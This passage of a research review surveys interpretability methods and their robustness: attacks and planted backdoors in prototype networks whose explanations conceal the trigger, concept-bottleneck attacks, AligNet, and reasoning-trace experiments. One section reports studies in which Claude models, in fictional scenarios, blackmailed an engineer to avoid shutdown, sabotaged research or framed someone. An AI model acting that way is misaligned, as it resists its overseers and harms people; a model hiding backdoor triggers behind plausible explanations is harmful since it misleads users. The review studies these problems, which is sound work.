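In the first experiment, the researchers added faint noise to images of correctly classified birds to make a prototype match the wrong part of the bird. The noise changed no pixel value by more than about 3% of its range. In one example, a head prototype matched the bird's stomach with a higher score than it had matched the real head, and the network still named the right species. The researchers tested the five best-matching prototypes on each of 200 images and counted a success if the match moved for at least one of the five. They succeeded on 99.5% of images with one network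 and 93.0% with another. Training the networks on perturbed images reduced these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but also lowered accuracy on clean photographs by about 20 points.

The second experiment involved no attacker. The researchers chose 100 of the 200 species at random and applied heavy JPEG compression to their training images. Such a difference between species might arise by accident if a dataset came from two sources. They then tested three networks on images with the same species compressed and on the original images.

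| Encoder | Same pattern as in training | Original images | Original images, after training with random compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2 | 44.8 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1 | 46.1 | 77.7 |
| VGG-19 | 81.1 | 49.6 | 76.3 |

The images of the other 100 species were identical in both tests, so the whole drop came from the species with compressed training images, whose accuracy must have fallen by roughly 60 to 70 points. The networks had learned compression as a shortcut, but their explanations gave no sign of it. The explanations showed matching bird parts with high scores, which fell sharply when the compression was removed.

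This is good evidence that prototypes do not prevent shortcuts, but we can't tell from it whether they make shortcuts worse, because Hoffmann and colleagues did not train an ordinary network on the same images. Their remedy, which does not depend on prototypes, was to compress training images at random, regardless of species. Accuracy on the original images then returned to within two points of normal.

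### Car parts as bird prototypes

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, changed the stored examples instead of the input. They trained ProtoViT, a newer prototype network built on a vision transformer, to classify birds. They then replaced each prototype with the closest patch, by the network's own measure, from a collection of car photographs, and retrained the final layer. In a milder version, the replacements came from bird species outside the dataset. The table gives percentage accuracy on ordinary bird photographs.

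| Encoder | Original prototypes | Unfamiliar birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5 | 79.7 | 77.8 |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1 | 84.2 | 83.6 |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2 | 85.6 | 85.7 |

With the best encoder, replacing every bird part with a car part lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. In one explanation, the network identified a least auklet mainly because its eye matched a headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of a possible 4.

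This result is less surprising given that Baniecki and Biecek chose car patches whose numbers were already close to those of the original prototypes, and that the final layer had 2,000 prototypes to combine. The network computes with the numbers, and the pictures only illustrate them. This is a serious problem for anyone who reads the pictures as the network's reasons. A viewer would notice a headlight but probably not a wing from the wrong species, and the network works about as well with either.

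Baniecki and Biecek also planted backdoors in PIP-Net models they had trained on skin lesions and bone x-rays. A backdoor makes a model change its answer when a small trigger appears in the image. Depending on the dataset and encoder, the trigger changed between 75% and 91% of predictions, while the explanations stayed close to the originals and often did not highlight the trigger. Accuracy on images without the trigger fell by about five points at most. This attack requires control over training, but medical images already contain accidental triggers, such as marks that coincide with one diagnosis. If a prototype network relied on such a mark, its explanations could also fail to highlight it.

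### Prototype networks for text

The best positive evidence comes from language. *Robust Text Classification* (Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues, 2023) added a prototype layer to three language models. The layer compares whole texts with its prototypes. The comparison models had the same encoders and frozen layers but no prototypes.

The tests used five automatic methods that swap or misspell words to try to make the model err. Applying each method to three encoders on three datasets gave 45 comparisons, and the attack succeeded less often against the prototype version in all of them. On film reviews, for instance, one method fooled ordinary BERT 99.9% of the time and the prototype version 79.8% of the time.

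These figures come from the most robust of many combinations of prototype settings. Prototype models also had an advantage against attacks aimed directly at each model when results were averaged over all settings. But on a fixed collection of altered texts that had fooled other models, they did better in 93.7% of conditions with the best settings and in only 31.2% on average. Ordinary models trained on altered texts beat the prototype models in 71.2% of conditions, although this training needs extra data.

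Legibility probably didn't cause the improvement. A penalty that draws training texts tightly around the prototypes, which should make each prototype easier to interpret, made the models less robust. A penalty that keeps prototypes close to real examples had no clear effect. Sourati and colleagues attribute the benefit to classifying texts by their distance from several central points instead of by a boundary between classes. This approach would work equally well if nobody could read the prototypes.

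The prototypes helped explain errors, but they added little information beyond the wrong answer itself because they mostly reflected the class labels. For example, when an attack changed "Saint Eigrad" to "St Eigrad" and a later "saint" to "street", the model classified a Welsh saint as a place, and its two most influential prototypes changed from people to places.

### Prototype networks under natural shift

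Direct comparisons of prototype networks and ordinary networks on naturally shifted images are hard to find. Baniecki and Biecek say they could not run the standard robustness benchmarks on PIP-Net or ProtoViT because nobody had trained these networks on ImageNet, and research had been limited to images of birds and cars. Enouen and Galhotra tested PIP-Net on Waterbirds and MetaShift, which involve a real change of surroundings, but they did not compare it with an ordinary network that had the same encoder.

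PIP-Net, a prototype network, is meant to abstain when nothing in an image matches its prototypes. In a small test of this, Baniecki and Biecek showed bird photographs to PIP-Net models they had trained on skin images and x-rays. The models treated about 65% of the photographs as familiar and never abstained. The researchers had been unable to reproduce the better results in the original PIP-Net paper.

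*Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares how random changes to images affect PixPNet, a prototype network, and an ordinary ResNet. The images come from a generator that turns a list of numbers with no assigned meaning into a picture, passing them through a layer of named concepts on the way. Random noise in the numbers varies the whole picture, while switching a concept might change the colour of a wing. On generated birds that both models had classified in the same way, PixPNet's answer changed slightly more often than the ResNet's in all four settings, for example in 44.0% of cases compared with 39.2%.

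Those figures measure stability, not accuracy. If the generator changes a bird's markings enough, it may have drawn another species, and a model would be right to change its answer. The result gives no reason to expect prototypes to help under natural shift, but it is only weak evidence that they hurt.

### Attacks that change the concepts

Baniecki and Biecek recommend concept bottlenecks over prototype networks where security matters, because named concepts should make shortcuts harder to hide, but they did not attack any bottlenecks themselves. Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) had already done so in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, the first systematic study of how well bottlenecks withstand attacks.

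Their attacks change the concepts but not the label, which is possible because many combinations of concepts lead to the same label. The model could grade a knee x-ray correctly but report a large bone spur that isn't there, and a doctor might then treat the spur. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the researchers could make a concept that was present disappear, on images that the model had classified correctly. For x-rays, where concepts have graded values, they counted large changes in the value instead.

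| Training | Digits | Birds | Knee x-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 67 | 66 | 62 |
| Sequential | 44 | 56 | 54 |
| Defended | 18 | 23 | 1 |

The defended model was trained on perturbed images, learning the concepts first and then everything together. Attacking the joint model without targeting the concept scores removed at most 4% of concepts, so the damage depended on targeting those scores.

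Sinha and colleagues conclude that joint training makes concepts more fragile because it ties them to the label. This fits the evidence on leakage, but their x-ray results are mixed. When they tried to disturb all the concepts at once, the concept values moved less in the joint model (0.57 on average) than in the sequential one (1.06). The study shows that a model's concepts can be wrong even when its label is correct. It can't show whether a bottleneck makes predictions more fragile, because it held the predictions fixed.

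Sridhar (2026) measures how far the concept scores must move before the label changes, in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*. For a linear final layer, the distance to the boundary between two classes is the difference between their class scores divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. In a model of 15 bird species with 312 attributes, the average distance was 0.46. Sridhar then added a training term that rewards larger distances. At one setting, the distance rose to 14.3 and accuracy fell from 72.2% to 70.2%.

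The paper's headline figure is much larger, a distance of more than 4,200 with accuracy preserved to within 2.2%. But in the paper's own results, the model with that distance was 61.6% accurate, a loss of more than ten points. The distance is also impossible as the paper defines it. Two lists of 312 scores between 0 and 1 can differ by at most √312, or about 17.7, so any classifier that gives different answers to different birds must have a boundary within that range. The defence may still help at moderate settings, but the very large distances are not evidence of security. The paper claims to be the first systematic study of such attacks, but Sinha and colleagues had studied them four years earlier.

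### Where bottlenecks gain and lose

Earlier studies disagreed about whether bottlenecks protect the final prediction. Zhang, Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rasheed and colleagues in which bottleneck models, especially sequentially trained ones, withstood weak and moderate attacks better than ordinary networks. To explain the conflict, Zhang, Hu and colleagues used their image generator to attack an ordinary ResNet-50 and a concept bottleneck model with the same encoder. One attack searched for the most damaging change to the generator's underlying code, and the other to its concepts. The table gives each model's accuracy in per cent after the attack, on generated bird images that both models had classified the same way beforehand.

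| Target of the attack | Strength | Ordinary network | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying code | 0.01 | 29.5 | 37.5 |
| Underlying code | 0.03 | 8.0 | 23.5 |
| Concepts | 0.01 | 72.0 | 60.5 |
| Concepts | 0.03 | 44.0 | 41.0 |

The bottleneck was more robust to attacks on the underlying code and less robust to attacks on the concepts. The researchers suggest that it filters out irrelevant variation but also gives an attacker a new target. The filtering is plausible, but the claim about a new target doesn't quite match the experiment. The attack changed the concepts in the generator, not the concept scores inside the bottleneck, and both models saw only the resulting picture. A simpler explanation is that a model restricted to concepts is more sensitive to changes in those concepts in the picture, which is partly what its designers want.

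The last row is also uncertain, because a three-point difference could easily be chance if this test used 200 images, as the paper's other tests did. With that many images, the 15.5-point difference in the second row is unlikely to be chance. Averaging predictions over many randomly altered copies of the input, a generic defence, raised both models' accuracy under attack in all eight cases, by 4 to 14.5 points.

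The bottleneck's advantage against attacks on the code disappeared when the changes were random. On birds, the bottleneck changed its answer slightly more often than the ordinary network at all nine noise strengths tested, whether the noise affected the code or the concepts. At one typical strength, the rates were 46.6% for the bottleneck and 42.2% for the ordinary network. Only one of the nine differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, which suggests that the two models were about equally stable.

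Zhang, Hu and colleagues also suggest that bottlenecks are most useful when the classes resemble one another. When they added similar classes to a dataset of ten everyday categories, the bottleneck's predictions usually changed less often with a ResNet encoder. But with DenseNet-161 and ten similar classes added, its predictions changed more often (11.5% compared with 8.5% under the strongest noise). The bottleneck also had no such advantage on bird species, which are similar classes too.

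### What worst-case tests leave open

An attack looks for the most harmful change within a permitted set, such as all noise below a certain strength. An ordinary distribution shift produces whatever changes happen to occur. If a model withstands every change in the set, it must also withstand any random mixture of them:

worst-case accuracy ≤ average accuracy over changes from the same set

The inequality gives a guarantee in one direction only. Suppose model A fails on 1% of the permitted changes to every image, while model B fails on 30% of images however they change but never on the others. A is then 99% accurate under random changes and 0% accurate under attack, while B is 70% accurate under both. A worst-case test would rank B above A, which is the wrong order for anyone worried about blurred photographs. Something similar may explain why the bottleneck beat the ordinary network when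 Zhang, Hu and colleagues attacked the code but not when they added random noise to it.

The guarantee also covers only the permitted set of changes. A network that resisted all noise of up to 3% per pixel could still fail when a waterbird appears on land, because a new background changes the pixels by far more than that. Proofs of robustness can also be too weak to use. For the ResNet and PixPNet, Zhang, Hu and colleagues could guarantee that the averaged prediction would survive one switched concept on fewer than 2% of images. Predictions on the other images might survive too, but the method could not prove it.

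Worst-case tests are much better at refuting a general claim. If developers say that a prototype match always reflects a likeness people can see, one match between a head and a stomach disproves it, however rarely such matches occur by chance. Worst-case tests are also the right choice when someone has a reason to fool the model or the person checking it. For accidental shifts, Hoffmann and colleagues' compression experiment is a better template because it uses a change that could happen in practice and measures accuracy before and after.

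## Experiments that teach human concepts without a bottleneck

Koh and colleagues' background test didn't show whether bottleneck models did better because of the concept labels or because their predictions had to pass through named units. Researchers can come closer to separating the two effects by teaching a network human concepts without changing its architecture. If that network also performs better on shifted data, the benefit doesn't require named units.

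By 2020, researchers were already trying one such method, called explanation-guided training. To teach a network which parts of an image to use, a program estimates which parts drove the network's decision, and training penalises the network when those parts lie outside the relevant object. More recent work teaches networks which things people consider similar.

### How AligNet works

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one that doesn't belong. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat, because the models give more weight to background colour and texture. AligNet, a method from Google DeepMind and its collaborators, uses such judgements to reorganise a network's internal representations. The results appeared in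 *Nature* as *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025), and the preprint (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) contains many further controls.

The human data come from THINGS, a collection of 4.7 million odd-one-out choices that 12,340 people made about 1,854 pictures. A large network trained directly on so few pictures would overfit to them and lose much of what it already knew. The researchers therefore began with a teacher, SigLIP-So400m, which is an image-and-text model similar to CLIP. They froze it and learned only a simple transformation of its embeddings, x′ = Wx + b. The similarity s of two images is the dot product of their transformed embeddings, and the probability that images i and j are the most alike of three is

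P(i, j) = exp(s_ij) / (exp(s_ij) + exp(s_ik) + exp(s_jk))

Training adjusts W and b to match these probabilities to the estimated distribution of people's choices, so the teacher also learns where people disagree. A penalty keeps W close to a plain rescaling, which preserves the teacher's finer distinctions. The teacher's agreement with people rose from 44.2% to 61.7%. Guessing would give 33.3%, and people's inconsistency limits any model to about 66.7%.

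The researchers then used the teacher to sort ImageNet's training photographs into clusters. They drew ten million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's probabilities for each triplet. They fine-tuned student networks to reproduce those probabilities, and penalized changes to the students' original weights.

Suppose the teacher gives the fox and cat a similarity of 3 and the other two pairs a similarity of 1. The teacher then assigns a probability of 79% to the fox and cat being most alike. A student that relies on backgrounds might score the fox and starfish at 2, the fox and cat at 1, and the cat and starfish at 0, which gives the fox and cat a probability of only 24%. The training loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's three probabilities are from the teacher's. It is 0.74 here and reaches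 zero only when the two sets of probabilities are equal.

The finished student's embedding is still a list of unnamed numbers that nobody can read, although pictures of animals, food and furniture now form separate groups in it. AligNet therefore tests human-like structure without legible units.

### What AligNet gains after a shift

Muttenthaler and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each network's embeddings before and after AligNet fine-tuning. They used four BREEDS benchmarks, in which the training and test images show different kinds of the same thing. For example, the class "dog" might contain Dalmatians and schnauzers in training but poodles and German shepherds in testing. AligNet improved every type of model on all four benchmarks. It also improved every model in their main comparison, by up to 9.5 percentage points, on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models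 tend to misclassify.

The gains were smaller on other shifts. Averaged over all models, accuracy rose by 5.6 points on ImageNet-A, 1.8 on corrupted images, and 1.4 on drawings, sculptures and other renditions. SigLIP students became slightly worse on corruptions and renditions. For SigLIP2, a newer and stronger model, Muttenthaler and colleagues describe the effect on these ImageNet tests as negligible or even detrimental. They expected AligNet to clarify categories, not to make models more robust to blur. The SigLIP2 result also suggests that better pretraining already provides some of what AligNet adds.

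The BREEDS results are weaker evidence of generalization than they seem, because BREEDS and AligNet's fine-tuning data both take their images from ImageNet. Before the test, a student has already been trained on images of poodles, and the teacher has trained it to represent them as similar to Dalmatians. Only the linear classifier has not been trained on poodles. A network trained from random weights on AligNet's triplets alone did as well as the pretrained students on two of the BREEDS benchmarks. But when it had to learn ImageNet's classes from one labelled example each, it reached only about 27%, compared with 56% for a SigLIP model of the same size. Results on ImageNet-A are better evidence of generalization, because its photographs do not come from the ImageNet training set.

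The paper also calls AligNet's robustness comparable to that of methods designed to improve robustness. This comparison relies on figures from a separate survey, which almost certainly measured something different. An ordinary vision transformer scores 34.3% on corrupted images in the survey, while the AligNet version scores 72.3%. Yet the average gain in AligNet's own before-and-after tests was 1.8 points.

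### How much of the gain comes from people

Copying a strong teacher might help a student even if the teacher had learned nothing from human judgements. To test this, the researchers repeated the procedure with the original SigLIP teacher, without the transformation fitted to people's choices. They compared the resulting students on one-shot classification, where the classifier gets one labelled image per class.

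Most of the improvement remained without the human judgements. The version with them did better in 80 of 110 combinations of model and dataset, a statistically significant difference but much smaller than the gain over the original networks. So the strong teacher contributed more to the improvement than people's judgements did. The control comparison covered only one-shot accuracy, so it is unclear how much of the ImageNet-A gain depends on human judgements.

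Some indirect evidence suggests that the human judgements contributed to the gains on BREEDS. The teacher network itself improved when the researchers fine-tuned it on AligNet, and it could not have gained by copying a stronger model. However, fine-tuning students directly on the human judgements in THINGS almost always lowered their one-shot accuracy on ImageNet below that of the original network. The judgements became useful only after the teacher had extended them to about a million images.

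AligNet shows that a network without a layer of named concepts can benefit from training on human similarity judgements. It can't show whether adding such a layer would help further. Testing that would require comparing a bottleneck network with an ordinary one, both trained on the same human data with the same teacher.

### Human-likeness across 491 models

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, tested whether existing networks that are more human-like generalize better. They compared 491 vision models with over 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. "Alignment" here means agreement with people about which images are alike, not anything about a model's values.

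Their theory predicts something odd, namely that models with very low alignment should also learn well from few examples. They imagine Alice teaching Bob about an object that only she can see. She may only answer questions such as "is it closer to the fox than to the starfish?" If Bob's sense of similarity differs from hers, a fraction ε of her answers will be wrong from his point of view. Each answer then carries this many bits of useful information:

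C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

With perfect agreement (ε = 0), each answer gives Bob one bit of information. At ε = 0.1 it gives him 0.53 bits, so he needs nearly twice as many answers, and at ε = 0.3 he needs more than eight times as many. At ε = 0.5 the answers give him no information. But at ε = 0.9 each answer gives him 0.53 bits again, because he can reverse every answer and be right 90% of the time. Learning performance should therefore follow a U-shaped curve as alignment increases.

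The models' few-shot performance on CIFAR-100 did follow a rough U-shaped curve, as did their accuracy on shifted versions of ImageNet. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, of groups of five models chosen by how strongly their similarity scores correlate with people's.

| Test images | Five most aligned | Five nearest the average | Five least aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 59.9 | 10.3 | 30.9 |
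| Renditions | 61.6 | 39.2 | 51.3 |
| Sketches | 48.1 | 26.9 | 38.1 |

These groups are small, and their membership depends on the measure. When the researchers ranked models by agreement on triplets instead, the top five scored 44.6% on ImageNet-A. The comparison also doesn't correct for each model's ordinary ImageNet accuracy. With that correction, the correlations between these test scores and a model's distance from average alignment were between 0.11 and 0.24 across all 491 models, so even the largest accounts for only about 6% of the remaining variation.

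The theory also fits the data less closely than the matching shapes suggest. It puts the bottom of the U at 50% agreement, where a model's comparisons are unrelated to a person's, but the statistical test puts it at the average alignment of the 491 models, which may be a different point. A model with unusually low alignment may organise images by something other than human similarity, without getting most comparisons backwards. Sucholutsky and Griffiths found that all the models from one family, BEiT, had very low alignment and high few-shot performance. How the BEiT models were trained could explain the left side of the U at least as well as reversed answers.

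Comparing existing models has a general weakness, because they differ in size, architecture and training data, and any of these could make a model both more human-like and more robust. Sucholutsky and Griffiths report that pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet raised both alignment and few-shot performance, as did training a model to imitate another. Correcting for ImageNet accuracy removes such influences only to the extent that they affect that accuracy. Many of the 491 models are also closely related, so they provide far fewer than 491 independent pieces of evidence.

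AligNet compares the same network before and after fine-tuning, which rules out differences in architecture and earlier training. It still needed a control because fine-tuning introduced a strong teacher along with the human judgements. The control, training networks to copy the unadjusted teacher, also counts against reading the U as causal. It raised one large network's correlation with human judgements from 0.04 to 0.54, compared with 0.75 under AligNet. If moving a network from low to moderate alignment were harmful in itself, this kind of training should have reduced one-shot accuracy, but it produced most of the average gain.

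### Language models with built-in concepts

Developers have also begun to put named concepts inside language models. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs. They extracted descriptive tags from millions of documents, merged the tags into more than 33,000 concepts, and trained a program to mark where each concept occurs in over a trillion tokens of text.

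A concept module sits between the main network and the layer that chooses words. The score of each possible word y is a sum:

score(y) = contributions of the individual concepts + residual

In Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B*, a person can see how much each concept added to a word's score and turn a concept up or down. A residual carries whatever the concepts don't account for. This gives the model a side channel, so the bottleneck is only partial. Guide Labs says in its announcement that on held-out text, over 84% of the contribution to each token comes from the concept module.

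The concept module appears to reduce capability only modestly. In experiments with matched computation, Madsen and colleagues found that it imposed a small penalty that stayed constant with scale. The full model came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. These results counter the objection that concept layers are impractical for language models, but none of them measures behaviour after a distribution shift. The concepts may also leak other information, as in Madsen and colleagues' example of a "sports" unit that also carries information about gender.

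*Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) provides a suitable test for concepts in ordinary language models. Researchers often represent such a concept as a direction in the model's internal activations, which they can use to detect the concept or to change the output. In the paper's training examples, the environment predicts the label almost perfectly, so a direction can look accurate while tracking only the environment. The test weakens, removes or reverses that link while keeping the proportion of each label fixed, then checks whether the direction still detects the concept and still changes the output as intended. For a model like Steerling, the same procedure would separate units that keep their meaning from units that only correlate with the concept in the training text.

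### Teaching a model why

A distribution shift can change how a language model behaves as an agent without making it less accurate. Anthropic saw this in its Claude 4 models, whose safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations. When given tools, a goal and a fictional crisis, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested which kinds of training would prevent this.

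Researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and put it in three fictional scenarios, where it could commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table gives the average rate of misconduct.

| Training examples | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | None | 22% |
| The AI behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
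| The same, with the AI explaining its values | 30 million | About 3% |
| More examples with explanations | 85 million | About 1% |
| The AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Every example in the second row shows an AI declining an opportunity much like those in the test, but training on these examples made only a modest difference. Adding the reasons for declining helped far more. The advice examples are the most interesting for generalization because their situation is quite different from the test. A user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the AI only discusses what the user should do. It has no tools and nothing of its own at stake. Training on these examples matched the best result with about 1/28 of the data.

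The model trained on advice also had the best overall score on a broader automated audit of misconduct, ahead of the models trained on the smaller and larger sets of test-like dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases like the test can make misconduct harder to detect, because it reduces misconduct on the test without improving behaviour much elsewhere. They cite Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such cases and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but misbehaved in less familiar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The two models differ in many other ways, so the fine-tuning experiments are stronger evidence.

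The experiments only partly support the paper's conclusion that reasons matter more than actions. To produce the explanations, the researchers instructed the model to value transparency, established rules and human decisions, then removed the instructions before training. The better examples therefore contained different values as well as more reasoning. The content of the advice data must also have mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without this rewriting, misconduct was 19% instead of about 1%. The unrevised responses were also advice about hard choices, written under an instruction to follow the constitution, so the mere presence of ethical discussion can't explain the improvement.

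Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs. The stories did not mention blackmail or resemble the test scenarios. Training on a large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In related experiments with a smaller model, the benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning. More varied training also helped. When the researchers added descriptions of tools to ordinary chat exercises, behavior in the test scenarios improved faster, even though the tools were useless in the exercises.

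This training puts human concepts such as honesty and oversight into the data, but nothing in the architecture forces the model to use them when it makes a decision. A model could learn to recite the constitution and act on something else. Kutasov and colleagues found that models which recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less, and they take this as a sign that the models had partly internalized its principles. But those models had trained on different amounts of constitutional text, which could have improved recall and reduced blackmail independently. They also found that models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe, and this gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5.

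## Experiments that change what the written reasoning says

Kutasov and colleagues changed the explanations in their training examples, but the better explanations also expressed different values. When a program can generate and check the reasoning, researchers can run a cleaner experiment. They train identical models on the same problems with the same correct answers and change only the trace in between:

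- A correct trace solves the problem step by step.
- A swapped trace is a correct trace for some other problem, so it reads well but has nothing to do with the question.
- A shuffled trace contains the right tokens, some or all of them in random order.
- With no trace, the model learns to give the answer immediately.

At test time, each model writes the kind of trace it was trained on and then answers. If models trained on swapped traces do better than models trained without traces, writing more text helps by itself. If models trained on correct traces do better than those trained on swapped ones, the content helps too. Testing on unfamiliar problems shows whether either benefit remains under a distribution shift.

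Writing more text can help a language model because it does a fixed amount of computation for each token. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a model that wrote meaningless filler tokens did almost as well as one that wrote out its reasoning, on a task whose parts could be worked on in parallel. Filler did not replace reasoning in which each step needs the result of the one before.

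### Explanations after the answer

In an early experiment on spurious correlations, Ross, Peters and Marasović (*Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, 2022) trained six language models to give an answer followed by a short explanation, using explanations written by people. In one task, the model judges whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. Training examples containing "sleeping" or "nobody" are unusually likely to be contradictions, so a model can often guess the answer from single words. The researchers collected test questions on which such cues pointed to the wrong answer.

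With 1,000 training examples, explanations raised one model's accuracy on these questions from 73.8% to 75.9%. Explanations shuffled among the examples lowered it to 71.3%. This suggests that the explanations' content mattered, although neither difference is large compared with the variation between training runs. With more data, up to 100,000 examples, the benefit tended to disappear, and on several measures most models relied more on the misleading cues. The second task used multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Explaining why the right answer was right raised accuracy on the hard questions by 2.2 points, while explaining why the other options were wrong lowered it by 3.7 points.

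The model wrote its explanation after its answer, so the answer could not depend on the explanation. Training on explanations could only change what the network learned, as training on bird attributes does in Koh and colleagues' multitask model. In the later experiments, models wrote their reasoning before their answers.

### Mazes

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. A correct trace records the operations of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells to explore and scores each one as the number of steps taken to reach it plus the distance left to the goal, ignoring walls. A cell that is four steps from the start, with three columns and two rows still to cross, scores 4 + 3 + 2 = 9. A* repeatedly takes the cell with the lowest score and adds its open neighbours to the list,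 until it reaches the goal. A program can replay a model's trace and find the first illegal operation.

The researchers trained one set of models on mazes from Wilson's algorithm, which have corridors without loops, and another on grids with randomly placed walls. They tested both sets on Kruskal and depth-first mazes, which also have no loops, and on Drunkard mazes, which resemble caves, with open chambers and many routes. The table gives the percentage of mazes for which each model found a legal path, even if it was not the shortest.

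| Training mazes | Traces | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | None | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Correct | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Swapped | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls | Correct | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls | Swapped | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

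Training on traces from unrelated mazes raised accuracy on Wilson mazes from 10.0% to 83.3%, slightly more than training on correct traces did. On unfamiliar maze types, the model trained on these swapped traces usually did better than the model trained on correct ones, and by a wide margin on Drunkard mazes. When the researchers repeated the random-wall training from a different starting point, the swapped-trace model scored higher on all five types, including Drunkard mazes, where it reached 87.8% compared with 66.3%.

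Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that models trained on swapped traces can generalize better than models trained on correct ones. But the swapped-trace model's lead was just as large on the random-wall mazes it had trained on (33 points) as on the unfamiliar Drunkard mazes. Correct traces therefore seem to have lowered performance in general, not specifically under distribution shift.

One likely reason is that real search traces are hard to write. The model has to keep track of every open cell in the maze, and one slip can spoil the rest of the search, whereas a swapped model can write any plausible search. Across the test mazes, the random-wall model with correct traces made a malformed operation in 31.1% of its traces, compared with 4.5% for its swapped counterpart. The gap also narrowed when the researchers trained both models further with rewards for correct paths. The correct-trace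 model's accuracy on Drunkard mazes rose from 62.1% to 91.2%, close to the swapped model's 99.2%, but the share of its correct answers with a valid trace fell from 85.2% to 45.7%.

### Grade-school arithmetic

Puduppully and colleagues, who include two of the maze researchers, ran a similar experiment in September 2026 with synthetic word problems. Here is one of them, slightly reworded:

Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees. Each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine). Each estuary has 2 walruses. Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea. How many organs does each salt marsh have?

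The problems use only the numbers from 0 to 22. A larger result wraps around, like hours on a clock, so 23 counts as 0 and 24 as 1. A correct trace has five steps.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ilea per manatee | Given | 18 |
| Manatees per salt marsh | 3 + 18 | 21 |
| Salivary glands per manatee | Same as manatees per salt marsh | 21 |
| Organs per manatee | 21 + 18 = 39, minus 23 | 16 |
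| Organs per salt marsh | 21 × 16 = 336, minus 14 × 23 | 14 |

The walruses are irrelevant, and the problem never mentions organs per manatee, so the model has to work out which quantities it needs. A program checks that each step uses the right quantities and that the arithmetic is correct.

The researchers trained small models on problems with up to 15 operations and tested them on problems with 20 to 23. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

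| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

On the longer problems, the swapped model did hardly better than a model that always answered zero, which would score about 15% because a single zero often carries through later multiplications. Giving the swapped model traces with the same number of operations as the real solution made no difference.

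The swapped model's 81.7% accuracy on familiar problems comes mostly from short ones. It solved nearly every problem with up to four operations but only 30% of those with eleven. One short problem asked for the number of bones in a shark, which equalled a given value of 11. The model wrote three lines about canned peas and canned broth, in which every quantity was zero, and then answered 11. It had clearly worked out the answer without using the reasoning it wrote.

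Shuffling the traces hurt accuracy much less than swapping them. The researchers always shuffled whole sentences, so the 10% setting scrambled 21% of the tokens and the 30% setting scrambled 29%. The lighter setting caused no measurable loss. It scored slightly higher than the correct traces, but that lead is well within the ten-point difference between two runs of the same recipe. The heavier setting cut accuracy at 20 operations almost in half, but the model still scored far above those with swapped traces or none.

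The shuffled block was unreadable, but it still held useful information. In one problem, the model took the correct values 13 and 22 from the block and used them in later steps. In another, it took 5 where it needed 19, and the error carried through to the answer. Shuffling keeps much of the text's information, while swapping removes it even though the text stays readable. Accuracy on long problems depended on that information. The order of the tokens must matter too, or heavier shuffling would have done less damage. When the shuffled block covers several steps, a result may come before the numbers needed to calculate it.

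### Why the two experiments disagree

Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the two shifts make different demands. A new type of maze changes the layout of a grid of fixed size, while a longer arithmetic problem requires more calculations in sequence. A network can do only a limited number of sequential steps without writing anything down, and beyond that limit its text has to contain real intermediate results.

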